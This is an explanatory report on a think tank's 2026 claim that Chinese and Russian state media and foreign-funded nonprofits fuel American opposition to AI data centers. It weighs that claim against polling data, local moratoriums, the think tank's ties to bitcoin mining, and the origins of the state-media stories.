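# The Bitcoin Policy Institute's allegation of foreign influence against US data centers

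## What the report alleges and who published it

On May 18, 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI), a think tank in Washington, DC that promotes bitcoin, published a report on the opposition to AI data centers in the United States. Its author, Sam Lyman, argues that three channels of foreign influence are converging on a halt to the construction of those data centers. The channels, which Lyman calls "vectors", are Chinese and Russian state media, a group of American nonprofits funded mainly by a businessman in Shanghai, and the foundations of European billionaires. Within a month, Republicans in both houses of Congress had drawn on the report in letters asking the executive branch to look into the matter.

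A data center is a building or campus full of computers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. AI companies train a model by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and then need more chips to answer users. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city, and neighbors worry about their bills, their water and the noise. In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans told Gallup they would oppose a data center in their area. Many towns and counties have responded with moratoriums, which temporarily halt the approval or construction of data centers. On March 25, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214).

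### The thesis and its concessions

Lyman starts the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) with state media, meaning news outlets that a government or ruling party owns or controls. He cites items from China's CGTN, China Daily and Global Times about electricity prices and troubled projects, and items from Russia's RT about local bans. He notes that Beijing pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers, and writes that this "asymmetry is what gives the operation away."

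Lyman next discusses the Singham network, the US nonprofits and media outlets that depend mainly on Neville Roy Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai. The network includes The People's Forum, the research institute Tricontinental and BreakThrough News. He says it has worked openly with Chinese state media and has spent nearly five years publishing against American AI infrastructure, AI companies and controls on chip exports.

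The European part of the argument is about funding. Lyman writes that six foreign-tied charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups. He focuses on two funders, the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation of the British billionaire Alan Parker. Some of the groups they support signed the coalition letter of December 8, 2025, in which the environmental group Food & Water Watch and more than 230 organizations it had brought together asked Congress for a national moratorium. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill 107 days after the letter.

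Lyman concedes that Americans have "legitimate concerns about water use, energy costs, and grid capacity" and that those concerns deserve a serious local hearing. "None of this is hidden," he says of the foreign activity, because the state outlets publish under their own names and the funding can be traced through tax filings and grant lists. He leaves it to law enforcement, the tax authorities and the intelligence agencies to determine whether the three streams formally coordinate. He claims only that their convergence on one policy outcome "is already documented".

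That is a large concession, because convergence is a much weaker claim than coordination. The Chinese government may want the US to build slowly, a Marxist publisher may dislike big corporations, and a climate foundation may object to new gas plants. All three would then support a moratorium without having communicated. The documents Lyman cites would look much the same whether or not anybody had organized the three streams, but the report repeatedly uses words like "operation" and "campaign", which suggest that somebody had.

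Publicity for the report went further than its text. In a press release the same day, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) attributed the whole $2 billion to Wyss's charities and Oak. Lyman's own figures are roughly $700 million for Wyss's charities and a little over $750 million for Oak, which leaves more than half a billion dollars from the other charities in the group. Fox News opened its story with a video in which CodePink, an antiwar group with funding from Singham, criticized a data center project in Utah. It told readers that, according to the report, this "wasn't a coincidence", but Lyman's text does not discuss the video. The blurb for Bitcoin Policy Hour's podcast episode *How China Hijacked Bernie & AOC's War on AI* (2026) credited Lyman with exposing a Chinese Communist Party operation "steering US AI policy", which he had not claimed to show.

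Lyman was more careful on Blockspace, a podcast about bitcoin mining and AI. One of the hosts, who lives in Oklahoma, had been hearing the same complaints about data centers from a conservative aunt, a progressive neighbor and a communist friend, and the hosts asked Lyman how that fit with a campaign run from the top. He answered that there "100% is" organic opposition, and that foreign influence was amplifying it. This claim is more modest and more plausible than saying that foreign influence started the opposition.

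The idea was also circulating before BPI took it up. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had raised it at an industry meeting in March. Two weeks before the report came out, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that some experts thought it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving the backlash. One of them, the technology scholar Samm Sacks, thought Chinese state media was probably "riding that wave" of American division over AI.

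### BPI, Lyman and the bitcoin miners

BPI was founded in 2021. Its founders, David Zell and Grant McCarty, had both worked on policy at BTC Inc, a bitcoin media company, according to their speaker biographies at Bitcoin Amsterdam and in Bitcoin Asia's *Grant McCarty*. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *WHO WE ARE* lists mining, energy and national security among the organization's research areas and states that it works "without direction from bitcoin companies, exchanges, or other interested entities". However, an NPR story published by Michigan Public, *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), and WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* describe BPI as an advocate for the crypto industry.

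BPI is a 501(c)(3), which under the US tax code is a charity and may not campaign for candidates. Citation Needed's *Bitcoin Policy Institute*, an entry in a tracker of crypto lobbying, identifies its lobbying arm, BPI Action, as a 501(c)(4), an advocacy group that may do more political work and need not publicly name its donors. Charities must report certain major donors to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but they may black out the names in the public copies, as Fortune (2026) explains.

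Dark money is political spending that the public cannot trace to its original donor. Lyman uses the term for the European billionaires' giving, although part of his evidence is a list of grants that the Wyss Foundation publishes. Citation Needed uses the term for BPI Action.

Little is public about who funds the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI). Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists a $250,000 grant from the Open Sats Initiative in 2022. BPI has announced a charitable grant from Xapo Bank, in Gibraltar, for a program aimed at British policymakers. Neither donor is a mining company. There must be other donors, since balance-sheet figures at Siviq show BPI's total assets rising from about $451,000 to $1.84 million between consecutive reporting dates.

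Lyman's career is more closely tied to data centers than BPI's known funding is. He came to BPI from the Treasury, where he was a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Secretary Scott Bessent. Before that he was public policy director at Riot Platforms, which his biography in the report describes as "a digital assets and AI infrastructure company". There he helped build out a one-gigawatt data center in Corsicana, Texas, according to *The CCP's War on American AI*, Ground News' summary of an interview he gave about the report. According to the interview's page on dossier.today, he described data centers as the "enriched uranium" of the contest with China.

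Riot is a bitcoin mining company, which means it runs specialized computers that compete to record the next batch of bitcoin transactions and earn new coins. In Michigan Public's *How the U.S. benefits when China turns its back on Bitcoin* (2022), an NPR reporter visited a Nebraska mining site and found rows of 40-foot shipping containers packed with such computers and industrial fans, humming at about 85 decibels. AI needs different chips and usually a better building, but it also needs land, cooling and, above all, a large grid connection, all of which mining companies already have.

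It often has a reason to give them up as well. ForkLog, a crypto news site, reported that CoinShares analysts estimated up to 20 percent of miners were operating at a loss. AI tenants pay steady rent. Riot signed a ten-year agreement with the chipmaker AMD for 25 megawatts, worth about $311 million, and far bigger deals followed. *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*, from Riot's lawyers at Foley & Lardner, describes a 191-megawatt lease to a leading AI lab at Rockdale, Texas, running to 2048. In November 2026, Basis Desk, a news site that uses AI to write its articles, published *Riot Signs $28B AI Lease for Corsicana Campus*. That lease covers the whole Corsicana site, which Lyman had worked on. A lobbying registration with the U.S. Senate lists Riot's business as bitcoin mining and data center development, in that order.

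So a moratorium would threaten income that miners are counting on, at least where they still have to build. The Rockdale lease, for example, provides its capacity in phases. The two industries have also grown closer socially. CleanSpark, a mining company, sponsored the episode of Blockspace on which Lyman appeared. One host remarked that the show had "pivoted to AI", and Lyman spoke of "a Bitcoin and AI community". Miners have also organized politically in their own name. The Washington Examiner's *Top bitcoin miners launch new group* (2024) reports that Riot, CleanSpark and Marathon Digital Holdings set up a 501(c)(4) to mobilize voters who favor crypto.

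These interests are a reason to expect certain kinds of error and check for them, such as leaving out a mundane explanation or wording a claim more strongly than the facts allow, but they don't make the report wrong. Whether a CGTN video about electricity prices exists doesn't depend on who points it out, and BPI is open about wanting the United States to lead in computing infrastructure. Lyman's past job at Riot is also poor evidence that Riot influenced what he wrote. Lyman himself argues that the public should know who is paying for the arguments it hears, so he has little ground to object to this scrutiny.

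### Public records and a diagram

Lyman worked from published material: state media articles, tax filings, grant lists, a New York Times investigation, a Delhi police charge sheet and letters from congressional committees. The report contains no original interviews or previously unseen documents. Domino Theory, a news site, faulted it for its "lack of rigorous independent investigation". The site also noted that Lyman used the same set of Chinese state media items that the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, had examined a month earlier. NPR found little direct evidence in the report that a joint campaign existed or was having much effect.

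Relying on public records limits what an author can find, although it is a respectable method and plenty of good work on lobbying uses nothing else. A grant list can show that money changed hands but rarely what the donor wanted in return, and it would not include any instruction Beijing might have given.

BPI also turned the argument into a diagram, which Lyman called "our schizo flow chart" on Blockspace. The interactive version has 28 nodes (people, organizations and events) and 39 connections, and runs from the Chinese Communist Party to S. 4214. BPI explains the nodes on a companion page, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI*, which lists 50 sources.

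Those notes connect Singham to the US Capitol through a chain of links. Singham funds Tricontinental, which publishes essays against American controls on chip exports. Xue Lan, a professor in Beijing who advises the Chinese government, also thinks the controls are counterproductive, and BPI treats the two positions as one. CGTN interviewed Xue about the controls, and Sanders then invited Xue to speak on a panel about the dangers of AI. Singham is also linked to CodePink through his wife, Jodie Evans, who co-founded it. The links differ in kind, and only Singham's funding of Tricontinental involves money. Even that leaves open what the money was for.

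Andy Masley criticized the diagram piece by piece in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. Masley is a blogger who regards much of the backlash against data centers as a panic, so he had no wish to defend the activists. His best example is a line between China and the Oak Foundation labeled "Oak Funding for BRI Projects". BRI is the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building ports, railways and power stations abroad. The line refers to $1 million that Oak gave in 2018 to ClimateWorks, an American climate charity, to help make the program less polluting, but a reader will probably assume it means that China influenced the foundation. The grant predates the AI building boom and had no connection with data centers. To his credit, Lyman quotes Oak's environmental explanation in the report, but he still presents the tie as troubling.

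The chart leaves out some of the report's cautions. Lyman wrote that when two related outlets publish on the same day, this is "often the signature of a coordinated messaging operation", and that 107 days from letter to bill "typically" distinguishes organized advocacy from spontaneous protest. Both claims appear in the chart's notes without "often" or "typically". The notes also describe all three channels as feeding "a single, coordinated messaging stream", a point the report left to investigators. These differences matter because many people will have seen the chart without reading the report, which takes 17 minutes. WIRED reported that Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind the disputed project in Utah, was soon using the chart in his own defense.

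### Four questions for each case

"Foreign influence" is a loose term. It can cover an article by a state broadcaster, a gift from a Swiss donor and a fake American on social media, and each of these calls for different evidence. It helps to ask the same four things every time:

1. Who spoke or paid?
2. Was it about data centers?
3. Did a foreign state direct it?
4. Did it change an outcome?

Influence is overt when the sender publishes it under its own name and covert when it hides who is behind it. Nearly everything Lyman's report describes is overt. State direction means that a government ordered, requested or controlled an activity, so agreeing with a government or doing things that happen to suit it does not qualify.

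American law makes a similar distinction. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States as agents of a foreign principal, such as a government or political party, to register with the Justice Department. Sharing a foreign principal's opinions does not make someone its agent.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Foreign donors certainly gave large sums, but Masley points out that most of the $2 billion was given over about ten years to hundreds of groups working on climate, conservation, health and other issues. Nobody has worked out how much of it paid for opposition to data centers, and he thinks the share was probably small. The donors are also private Europeans, so even a large share wouldn't show whether the Chinese government was involved.

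A March 2026 China Daily article about American electricity bills supports the allegation better, because it is about data centers and the newspaper is openly part of China's state media system. Lyman offers no evidence that the article changed any county commissioner's vote.

Covert activity can fail the same test. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of accounts, probably Chinese, that posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. OpenAI thought a private company working for provincial governments had probably run the accounts, which suggests a link to the Chinese state, though not necessarily to its leadership. The posts attracted little attention. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already," according to a story carried by Michigan Public.

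Effects are the hardest thing to establish because that requires judging what would have happened anyway, and most Americans already did not want a data center nearby. A real effect also need not have a foreign state behind it. In Prince George's County, Maryland, a small socialist party whose leaders overlap with those of Singham's nonprofits helped bring about a pause in permits, as BPI's second report described in June. Masley accepts that case as the clearest BPI has, but notes that BPI did not find Singham funding the party, which is older than Singham's network.

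## How opposition to data centers grew in the United States

Public opinion of data centers was favorable in 2023, even in Virginia, a global hub for the industry. In a Washington Post-Schar School poll that year, 69 percent of the state's voters said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community. The share ranged from 58 percent in the outer suburbs of Northern Virginia to 79 percent in the west of the state (Cardinal News, 2026), so local officials had good reason to court developers. When the pollsters repeated the question on March 26–31, 2026, only 35 percent were comfortable (Halper, Clement and colleagues, *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them*).

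### The polls

Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, has asked registered voters nationwide the same question in four polls. Its pollsters explain that data centers house the servers that "power the internet, apps, and artificial intelligence" and then ask, "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" In August 2025, about 43 percent were in support and 42 percent were opposed. In February 2026, 28 percent were in support and 52 percent were opposed. By the second half of May, support was 21 percent and opposition was 71 percent. In the latest poll, on August 8–13, 75 percent were opposed. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that more than six in ten were strongly opposed.

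Gallup first asked about data centers in its survey of March 2–18, 2026, so it has no earlier results for comparison. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent of adults opposed building a data center "to support artificial intelligence" in their area, 48 percent strongly and 23 percent somewhat. In the same survey, only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

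The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of people opposed to new data centers "in their area" rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in a survey that ran from June 16 to July 19. People's expectations of AI barely changed over the same months, which suggests that the increase came from concerns about the data centers themselves.

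The levels in these polls aren't directly comparable. In February and March 2026, three pollsters found that 49, 52 and 71 percent of Americans were opposed. Much of the gap probably comes from the answer options. Annenberg lets people say they neither support nor oppose a data center, and a quarter of them did so in the summer. About a fifth of Heatmap's February respondents took no side, but only about 2 percent of Gallup's did. The populations also differ, since Heatmap polls registered voters and Gallup polls all adults. In Virginia the question was about feeling "comfortable", which is a lower bar than support.

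Polls still give very different results. In August 2026, the same month as Heatmap's 75 percent figure, ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) put opposition at 46 percent and support at 26 percent. Opposition has grown on every question that pollsters have repeated, so comparing ITIF's 46 percent with Gallup's 71 percent would wrongly suggest that the backlash was fading.

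In a June poll covered in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Most must therefore have formed their view from news, social media, their bills or each other. That leaves more room for persuasion, foreign or domestic, than the usual picture of neighbors disturbed by noise suggests.

### Projects, bans and ballots

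Local opponents were stopping projects well before the national polls moved. Data Center Watch, a tracking effort by the research firm 10a Labs, published its first count in the spring of 2025. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* attributes $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones to local opposition over the previous two years. It also counts at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. Exponent (2025) was discussing the $64 billion figure by May 15 of that year.

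Opposition then grew faster. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) estimates that opponents blocked or delayed another $98 billion in projects between April and June, more than in all the earlier quarters since 2023. That was most of the 2025 total by value, which came to $156 billion across at least 48 projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first three months of 2026. The figures fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

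These totals combine canceled projects with delayed ones. Delayed projects made up nearly three quarters of the original $64 billion. Heatmap, which counts only cancellations over local opposition, found roughly 25 in the first quarter of 2026. That is a third of Data Center Watch's number, but as many as Heatmap found in all of 2025, according to the figure Caltech cites.

The available count for the third quarter of 2026 comes from another tracker, Relae. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that community pushback stopped 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier. The 16 projects were worth an estimated $64 billion, which coincidentally matches Data Center Watch's first total. Local governments stopped eleven of the 16 through formal denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

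The number of opposition groups has grown even faster, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later (Fortune, 2026). Some of that increase may come from better counting.

Local restrictions have also spread. By August 2026, Heatmap had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers. Some did so when no project had been proposed there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns, and Independence County, Arkansas, which cited its water supply and barred data centers through 2031.

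States have been more hesitant. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums in the first quarter of 2026, and Maine got furthest. In April its legislature voted to block new data centers drawing more than 20 megawatts until the fall of 2027, but Gov. Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits in June. A month earlier, Gov. Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, had called the matter "a local decision for municipalities," according to Heatmap. On July 14 she paused state environmental permits for up to a year by executive order, without signing the bill. In Texas, Gov. Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit and a pause on new grid connections.

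On November 3, 2026, data centers were on the ballot in 41 local contests, 21 of them in Ohio. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of them, passing five complete bans and twelve partial ones among other measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. These results somewhat overstate the opponents' strength, because questions tend to reach the ballot where people already care enough to put them there.

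Candidates also ran on the issue. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". In a Michigan congressional district, the Democrat William Lawrence took up the subject because voters kept raising it, and won his primary. It is hard to say how many votes the issue changed. In September, Data Center Watch had found "limited evidence" that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

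### What people object to

In April 2026 Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned data centers' use of resources, with water and energy at 18 percent each. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher utility bills. In a June poll for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment".

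Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills because a utility that builds a transmission line to connect one can often recover the cost from all its customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 such projects approved in 2024 in seven states of the PJM grid region, at a combined cost of about $4.3 billion. Ordinary transmission charges covered more than 95 percent of it. At an event in upstate New York, a resident compared a bill of $250.13 from October 2025 with one of $528.57 from July 2026. The bills are from different seasons, and neither they nor the regional total show how much of a household's increase is due to data centers, but a comparison like that is persuasive to people at such an event.

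Tax breaks are a second financial grievance. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, cites estimates that exemptions for data centers cost Georgia $2.5 billion in a single year, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion. The local benefits can go unnoticed. Loudoun County, Virginia, has cut property tax rates by 30 percent over a decade with the help of data center revenue, but Halper and colleagues report that only 25 percent of its voters see a positive effect on those rates.

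Residents also object to living beside data centers, whose cooling systems and backup generators are noisy. In Aldie, Virginia, Amazon has put data centers as close as 50 feet from houses. Secrecy has added to the opposition. Some developers have had local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents learn late who is coming and on what terms. Several states have moved to restrict these agreements.

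The complaint about water is the easiest to trace. Masley found that Google searches for "AI water" first jumped in May 2025, when Bloomberg and then The New York Times published prominent stories about it. In his experience, people who bring up water usually mention one of those two articles. He says he can also trace most of the popular talking points to American reporting, often reporting he considers clumsy or overconfident. The timing of the searches supports his claim about water, but he admits that the rest of his evidence is anecdotal. Knowing where an argument was first published also doesn't show who spread it afterward.

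Masley also argues more broadly that American electricity use had been flat for so long that few people had seen large new industrial sites go up, and that a dislike of building had gone unnoticed because there was little to oppose. He points out that about 30 percent of proposed solar and wind projects are also canceled because of local opposition, zoning and trouble connecting to the grid. If that comparison holds up, Americans are treating data centers roughly as they treat other large projects.

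### Republicans and Democrats

Majorities of both parties oppose having a data center nearby, but opposition is more common among Democrats. In Heatmap's August poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats. Annenberg found that 54 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats were opposed. Opposition has also grown more among Democrats. In Virginia, the share of Democrats who would be comfortable with a data center fell by 44 points in three years, to 28 percent.

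The idea of a national moratorium came from the left, with the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, but 55 percent of Republicans in a May Heatmap poll said they would support one. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) carried a headline with a separate 55 percent figure, saying that Republicans headed that share of the opposition. This figure most likely comes from a tally, in Data Center Watch's first report, of elected officials who had publicly opposed projects in their districts. Such a tally depends on where developers want to build, and it will include many Republicans if developers favor rural land. The figure can't mean that most opponents are Republicans, since polls show more opposition among Democrats.

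Politicians have followed their voters. Keith (2026) reports in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* that both nominees for governor of Ohio called for some form of moratorium in the summer of 2026. The Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, said property taxes were the only concern Ohioans raised with him more often than data centers. In solidly Republican Montgomery County, Missouri, residents have sued the county over an Amazon project, while their Republican governor celebrated a Google project across the road.

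Jim Prosser, a communications consultant in Silicon Valley, told Axios, which published *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, that if Abbott and Hochul agree on something, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop". This is a fairly good argument against the idea that a campaign by left-wing nonprofits explains the opposition, because Marxist publishers are unlikely to have many readers in rural Missouri. It is a weaker argument against the idea that covert accounts are responsible, since they can pose as conservatives as easily as progressives.

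### What came first

The dates rule out the version of the allegation in which the people BPI accuses started the local fights. Masley dates the Singham network's first material specifically about data centers to mid-2025 at the earliest, and notes that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by then. The $98 billion from the second quarter of 2025 strengthens his case. The coalition letter to Congress came later, in December.

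Nearly all of the national swing in public opinion in Heatmap's polls came after August 2025, as did much of the foreign-linked material. Timing therefore can't exclude a foreign contribution to that swing, although it can for the early local fights. Foreign messages could also have hardened opinions that people already held, or given a local group a useful slogan, and polls taken every few months would not detect either effect. Detecting them would take evidence about who saw the material and whether they changed their minds more than similar people who didn't see it.

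The domestic explanations also rest partly on timing, but they apply to far more people. Embold Research's *Internal Energy Poll* (2025) surveyed 2,160 registered voters on August 26–29, 2025. Ninety-seven percent said their household paid an energy bill, and 70 percent of those said it had gone up over the past year. Sixty-five percent of all respondents had already seen or heard at least some news about data centers. China Daily published its article about American electricity bills about seven months later.

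## Chinese state media and the Capitol panel

Lyman bases the state media part of his case on four news items, including that China Daily article. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute report, he writes that Beijing's English-language outlets are "openly campaigning" against American data centers under their own names. Nobody disputes who published the items, but people disagree about their significance.

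| Outlet | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| CGTN, China's state broadcaster (video) | October 2025 | Data centers built for AI have caused a "major spike in energy prices" on the West Coast, in the Mid-Atlantic and in New England |
| China Daily | March 12, 2026 | The AI boom is sending American electricity bills up sharply |
| Global Times | April 2026 | American data centers face a "difficult birth" because of US trade policy and a dependence on Chinese electrical equipment |
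| RT, Russia's state broadcaster | By late April 2026 | Campaigns are under way to ban data centers in Maine, New York, South Carolina and Oklahoma |

Four items are not many given how much these outlets publish, and Lyman could have added others. In November, for example, Mphuthing (2025), in *AI data center boom drives U.S. electricity costs higher*, told CGTN's audience that costs were rising "in large part" because of data centers. But Lyman doesn't say how often the outlets covered the subject, or whether they gave it more attention than other American problems. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell a campaign from ordinary coverage.

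### Where the stories came from

The China Daily article reads like a conventional business story. *AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing* (Lin, 2026), reported from New York, begins with the co-owner of a brewery in Saratoga Springs whose electric bill had doubled in a month, which he had already told a local television station. Lin's other sources are also American and include a forecast from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an interview with an economist at Siena University, and a news release from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM's latest auction, in which power plants commit to being available in future years, had fallen 6,623 megawatts short of what the grid needed. Lin calls data centers "one key factor" in higher prices, also mentions a cold winter and tight gas supplies, and doesn't call for a halt to construction.

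Lyman slightly overstates the article's claim. He writes that it calls power demand from data centers "a new source of economic strain", but Lin used those words about electricity prices in general. American media had also covered the problem earlier. Lin cites Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, who had explained it six months before in PBS News Hour's *How AI is driving a sharp rise in electricity bills* (2025).

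The CGTN video is poorer work. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* describes it most fully. An apparently AI-generated narrator calls data centers "a major devourer of energy" and adds that America's older grid and the cost of rebuilding it have also raised prices. Lyman leaves out the point about the grid.

Even with that qualification, the video blames data centers for increases that had other causes. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, California's electricity rates rose 64 percent from 2019, or 30 percent after inflation, and wildfire costs accounted for 40 percent of the increase at least through 2024. In New England, the firm points to storm repairs, natural gas prices and the cost of meeting renewable energy rules. CGTN was closer to the truth about the Mid-Atlantic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published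 the same month as the video, reported that the price of future power capacity there had risen more than 1,000 percent in two years and attributed the increase largely to AI. CGTN carelessly, and perhaps deliberately, presented a real regional problem as one affecting both coasts, but an American viewer could have heard the core of the claim from Axios.

The Global Times item fits Lyman's account worst. It is probably the English version of an editorial that the paper's Chinese edition ran on April 2, 2026. Chinascope's *Huanqiu Editorial* (2026) summarizes the Chinese text, which relied on a Bloomberg report that nearly half of the AI data centers planned in the United States for the year might be delayed or canceled because of a shortage of transformers, switchgear and batteries, many of which come from China. The editorial blamed tariffs and trade restrictions and called for more cooperation.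 Buying Chinese transformers, as this advice implies, would help Chinese exporters, but it would also get American data centers finished sooner, which is close to the opposite of a moratorium.

Lyman writes that RT was "promoting campaigns" to ban data centers. In the passage the Free Beacon quotes, RT attributes the objections to residents, who were "arguing that power grids would become overloaded and electricity prices would rise." RT probably got its list of states from American news. On April 2, PYMNTS's *Maine Set to Become First State to Ban AI Data Centers* (2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal story about Maine's bill and mentioned similar bills in at least ten other states, naming New York, South Carolina and Oklahoma. RT named the same four states in the same order, though this doesn't prove that it was following the Journal.

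Lyman also mistakenly calls Global Times a "tabloid subsidiary" of China Daily. It belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and the two share material. *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026), for instance, is a Global Times editorial published by People's Daily. The Free Beacon had already made the same error, and Lyman may well have picked it up there. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because the party controls all three Chinese papers.

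### The asymmetry argument

Lyman's main reason for seeing an operation in this coverage is the contrast with what China does at home. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, had drawn the same contrast on May 1 in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026), and it reappears in the Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

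1. The Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers.
2. Chinese state media tell Americans that data centers are harmful.
3. A government that does both must be trying to slow American construction while it speeds up its own.
4. The coverage is therefore an influence operation.

China does subsidize the power, but Lyman leaves out a condition. Leamer describes local governments cutting electricity bills by up to 50 percent for AI data centers that use domestic chips, so the subsidy is partly a way to get companies to buy Chinese chips. Lyman also drops "up to" in his conclusion, where he says the state cuts the bills of large data centers "in half". Neither omission matters much to the argument, since China plainly wants more data centers.

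Chinese outlets have told American readers about the costs of data centers. Lin's article ran in the Americas section of China Daily's website. Lyman goes further and writes that Beijing's media portray data centers as "environmentally and economically dangerous", but the Chinese passages he quotes are about prices and equipment. The clearest environmental complaint in the Free Beacon's collection, that data centers were keeping old coal plants open, came from Iran's Fars News Agency, which Lyman doesn't mention.

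The inference from these two facts to a purpose is weak. A government might well subsidize its own data centers and criticize American ones to hold the Americans back. But state media with no such plan would probably run the same stories, because they praise their own country and dwell on a rival's problems on most subjects. The contrast would be expected either way, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

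In WIRED's *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, Graham Webster, a research scholar at Stanford, called it "totally normal" for English-language Chinese media to pick up storylines from American media, and compared the practice to the way wire services work. He also thought the signs Lyman had pointed to didn't match documented Chinese influence campaigns. The origins of the four items mostly support his first point. Lin's sources were American, the Global Times editorial started from Bloomberg, and RT seems to have started from the Wall Street Journal.

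Webster's explanation is incomplete. Editors choose which foreign stories to pick up, and an outlet that keeps choosing unflattering ones is acting more deliberately than a wire service. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told WIRED that Chinese state media and connected actors have a pattern of amplifying real American grievances to make the country look bad. His view is close to the modest version of the allegation that Lyman gave on Blockspace. But making the United States look bad is a different aim from stopping its data centers, even if the same article could serve both.

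Russian and Iranian state media ran similar stories, which also suggests a broader motive, since neither country is competing with the United States to build data centers on anything like China's scale. A wish to embarrass Washington would explain the coverage in all three countries, while Lyman's explanation works only for China's.

Darren Linvill, who co-leads a center at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence online, told NPR that Chinese state media appear much more interested in promoting China's data centers than in American ones. In his view, Beijing cares more about what foreigners think of China than about what they think of developments at home.

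In several Global Times pieces, American power shortages appear mainly to make Chinese abundance look impressive. Three days before Lin's article, the outlet published *The end of AI is electricity* (2026), a press release celebrating China's advantage in electric power. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) describes a late-August visit to a computing hall in Zhengzhou that houses a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI processors. The article's subheading calls electricity "Washington's shortest stave", after the idea that a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Lyman quotes a similar Global Times story, about a "week of breakthroughs" in Chinese technology, as evidence of hypocrisy, but it is also what Linvill would expect to find.

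Linvill gave NPR no figures, and Alethea, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, agrees with Lyman that the English-language outlets are campaigning against American data centers. Both sides could be partly right. An outlet could intend its articles about American electricity bills to do damage even if it publishes ten times as many about Chinese computing.

A better sign that Chinese media see something to gain came after the report. On November 9, 2026, six days after the midterm elections, the Global Times asked in an editorial on the People's Daily website whether North American companies could build AI data centers in China. The editorial discussed an online joke about "US data, computing in China", which suggests that companies blocked at home may have little choice but to build abroad. It treats American obstacles as an opening for Chinese business. That gives China a motive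 to welcome the obstacles, but it doesn't show that China helped create them.

The party controls these outlets, so it is responsible for what they publish, and their editors presumably know what it likes without having to ask. A specific instruction to attack American data centers may exist, but Lyman doesn't produce one. He also gives no audience figures for any of the four items.

Chinese state media have also answered the allegation. Gong and Hu's *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (2026), in Science and Technology Daily, claimed that the accusers had provided no evidence at all, citing WIRED. This is wrong about OpenAI, which had published some of the images made by accounts it banned. In August, Global Times' *Texas governor rejects X's claim of Chinese influence in US data-center debate* (2026) relayed Gov. Abbott's statement that his own pause had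 nothing to do with China. A state newspaper's denial is weak evidence by itself, but Abbott's remark is stronger because a Republican governor has no reason to protect Beijing.

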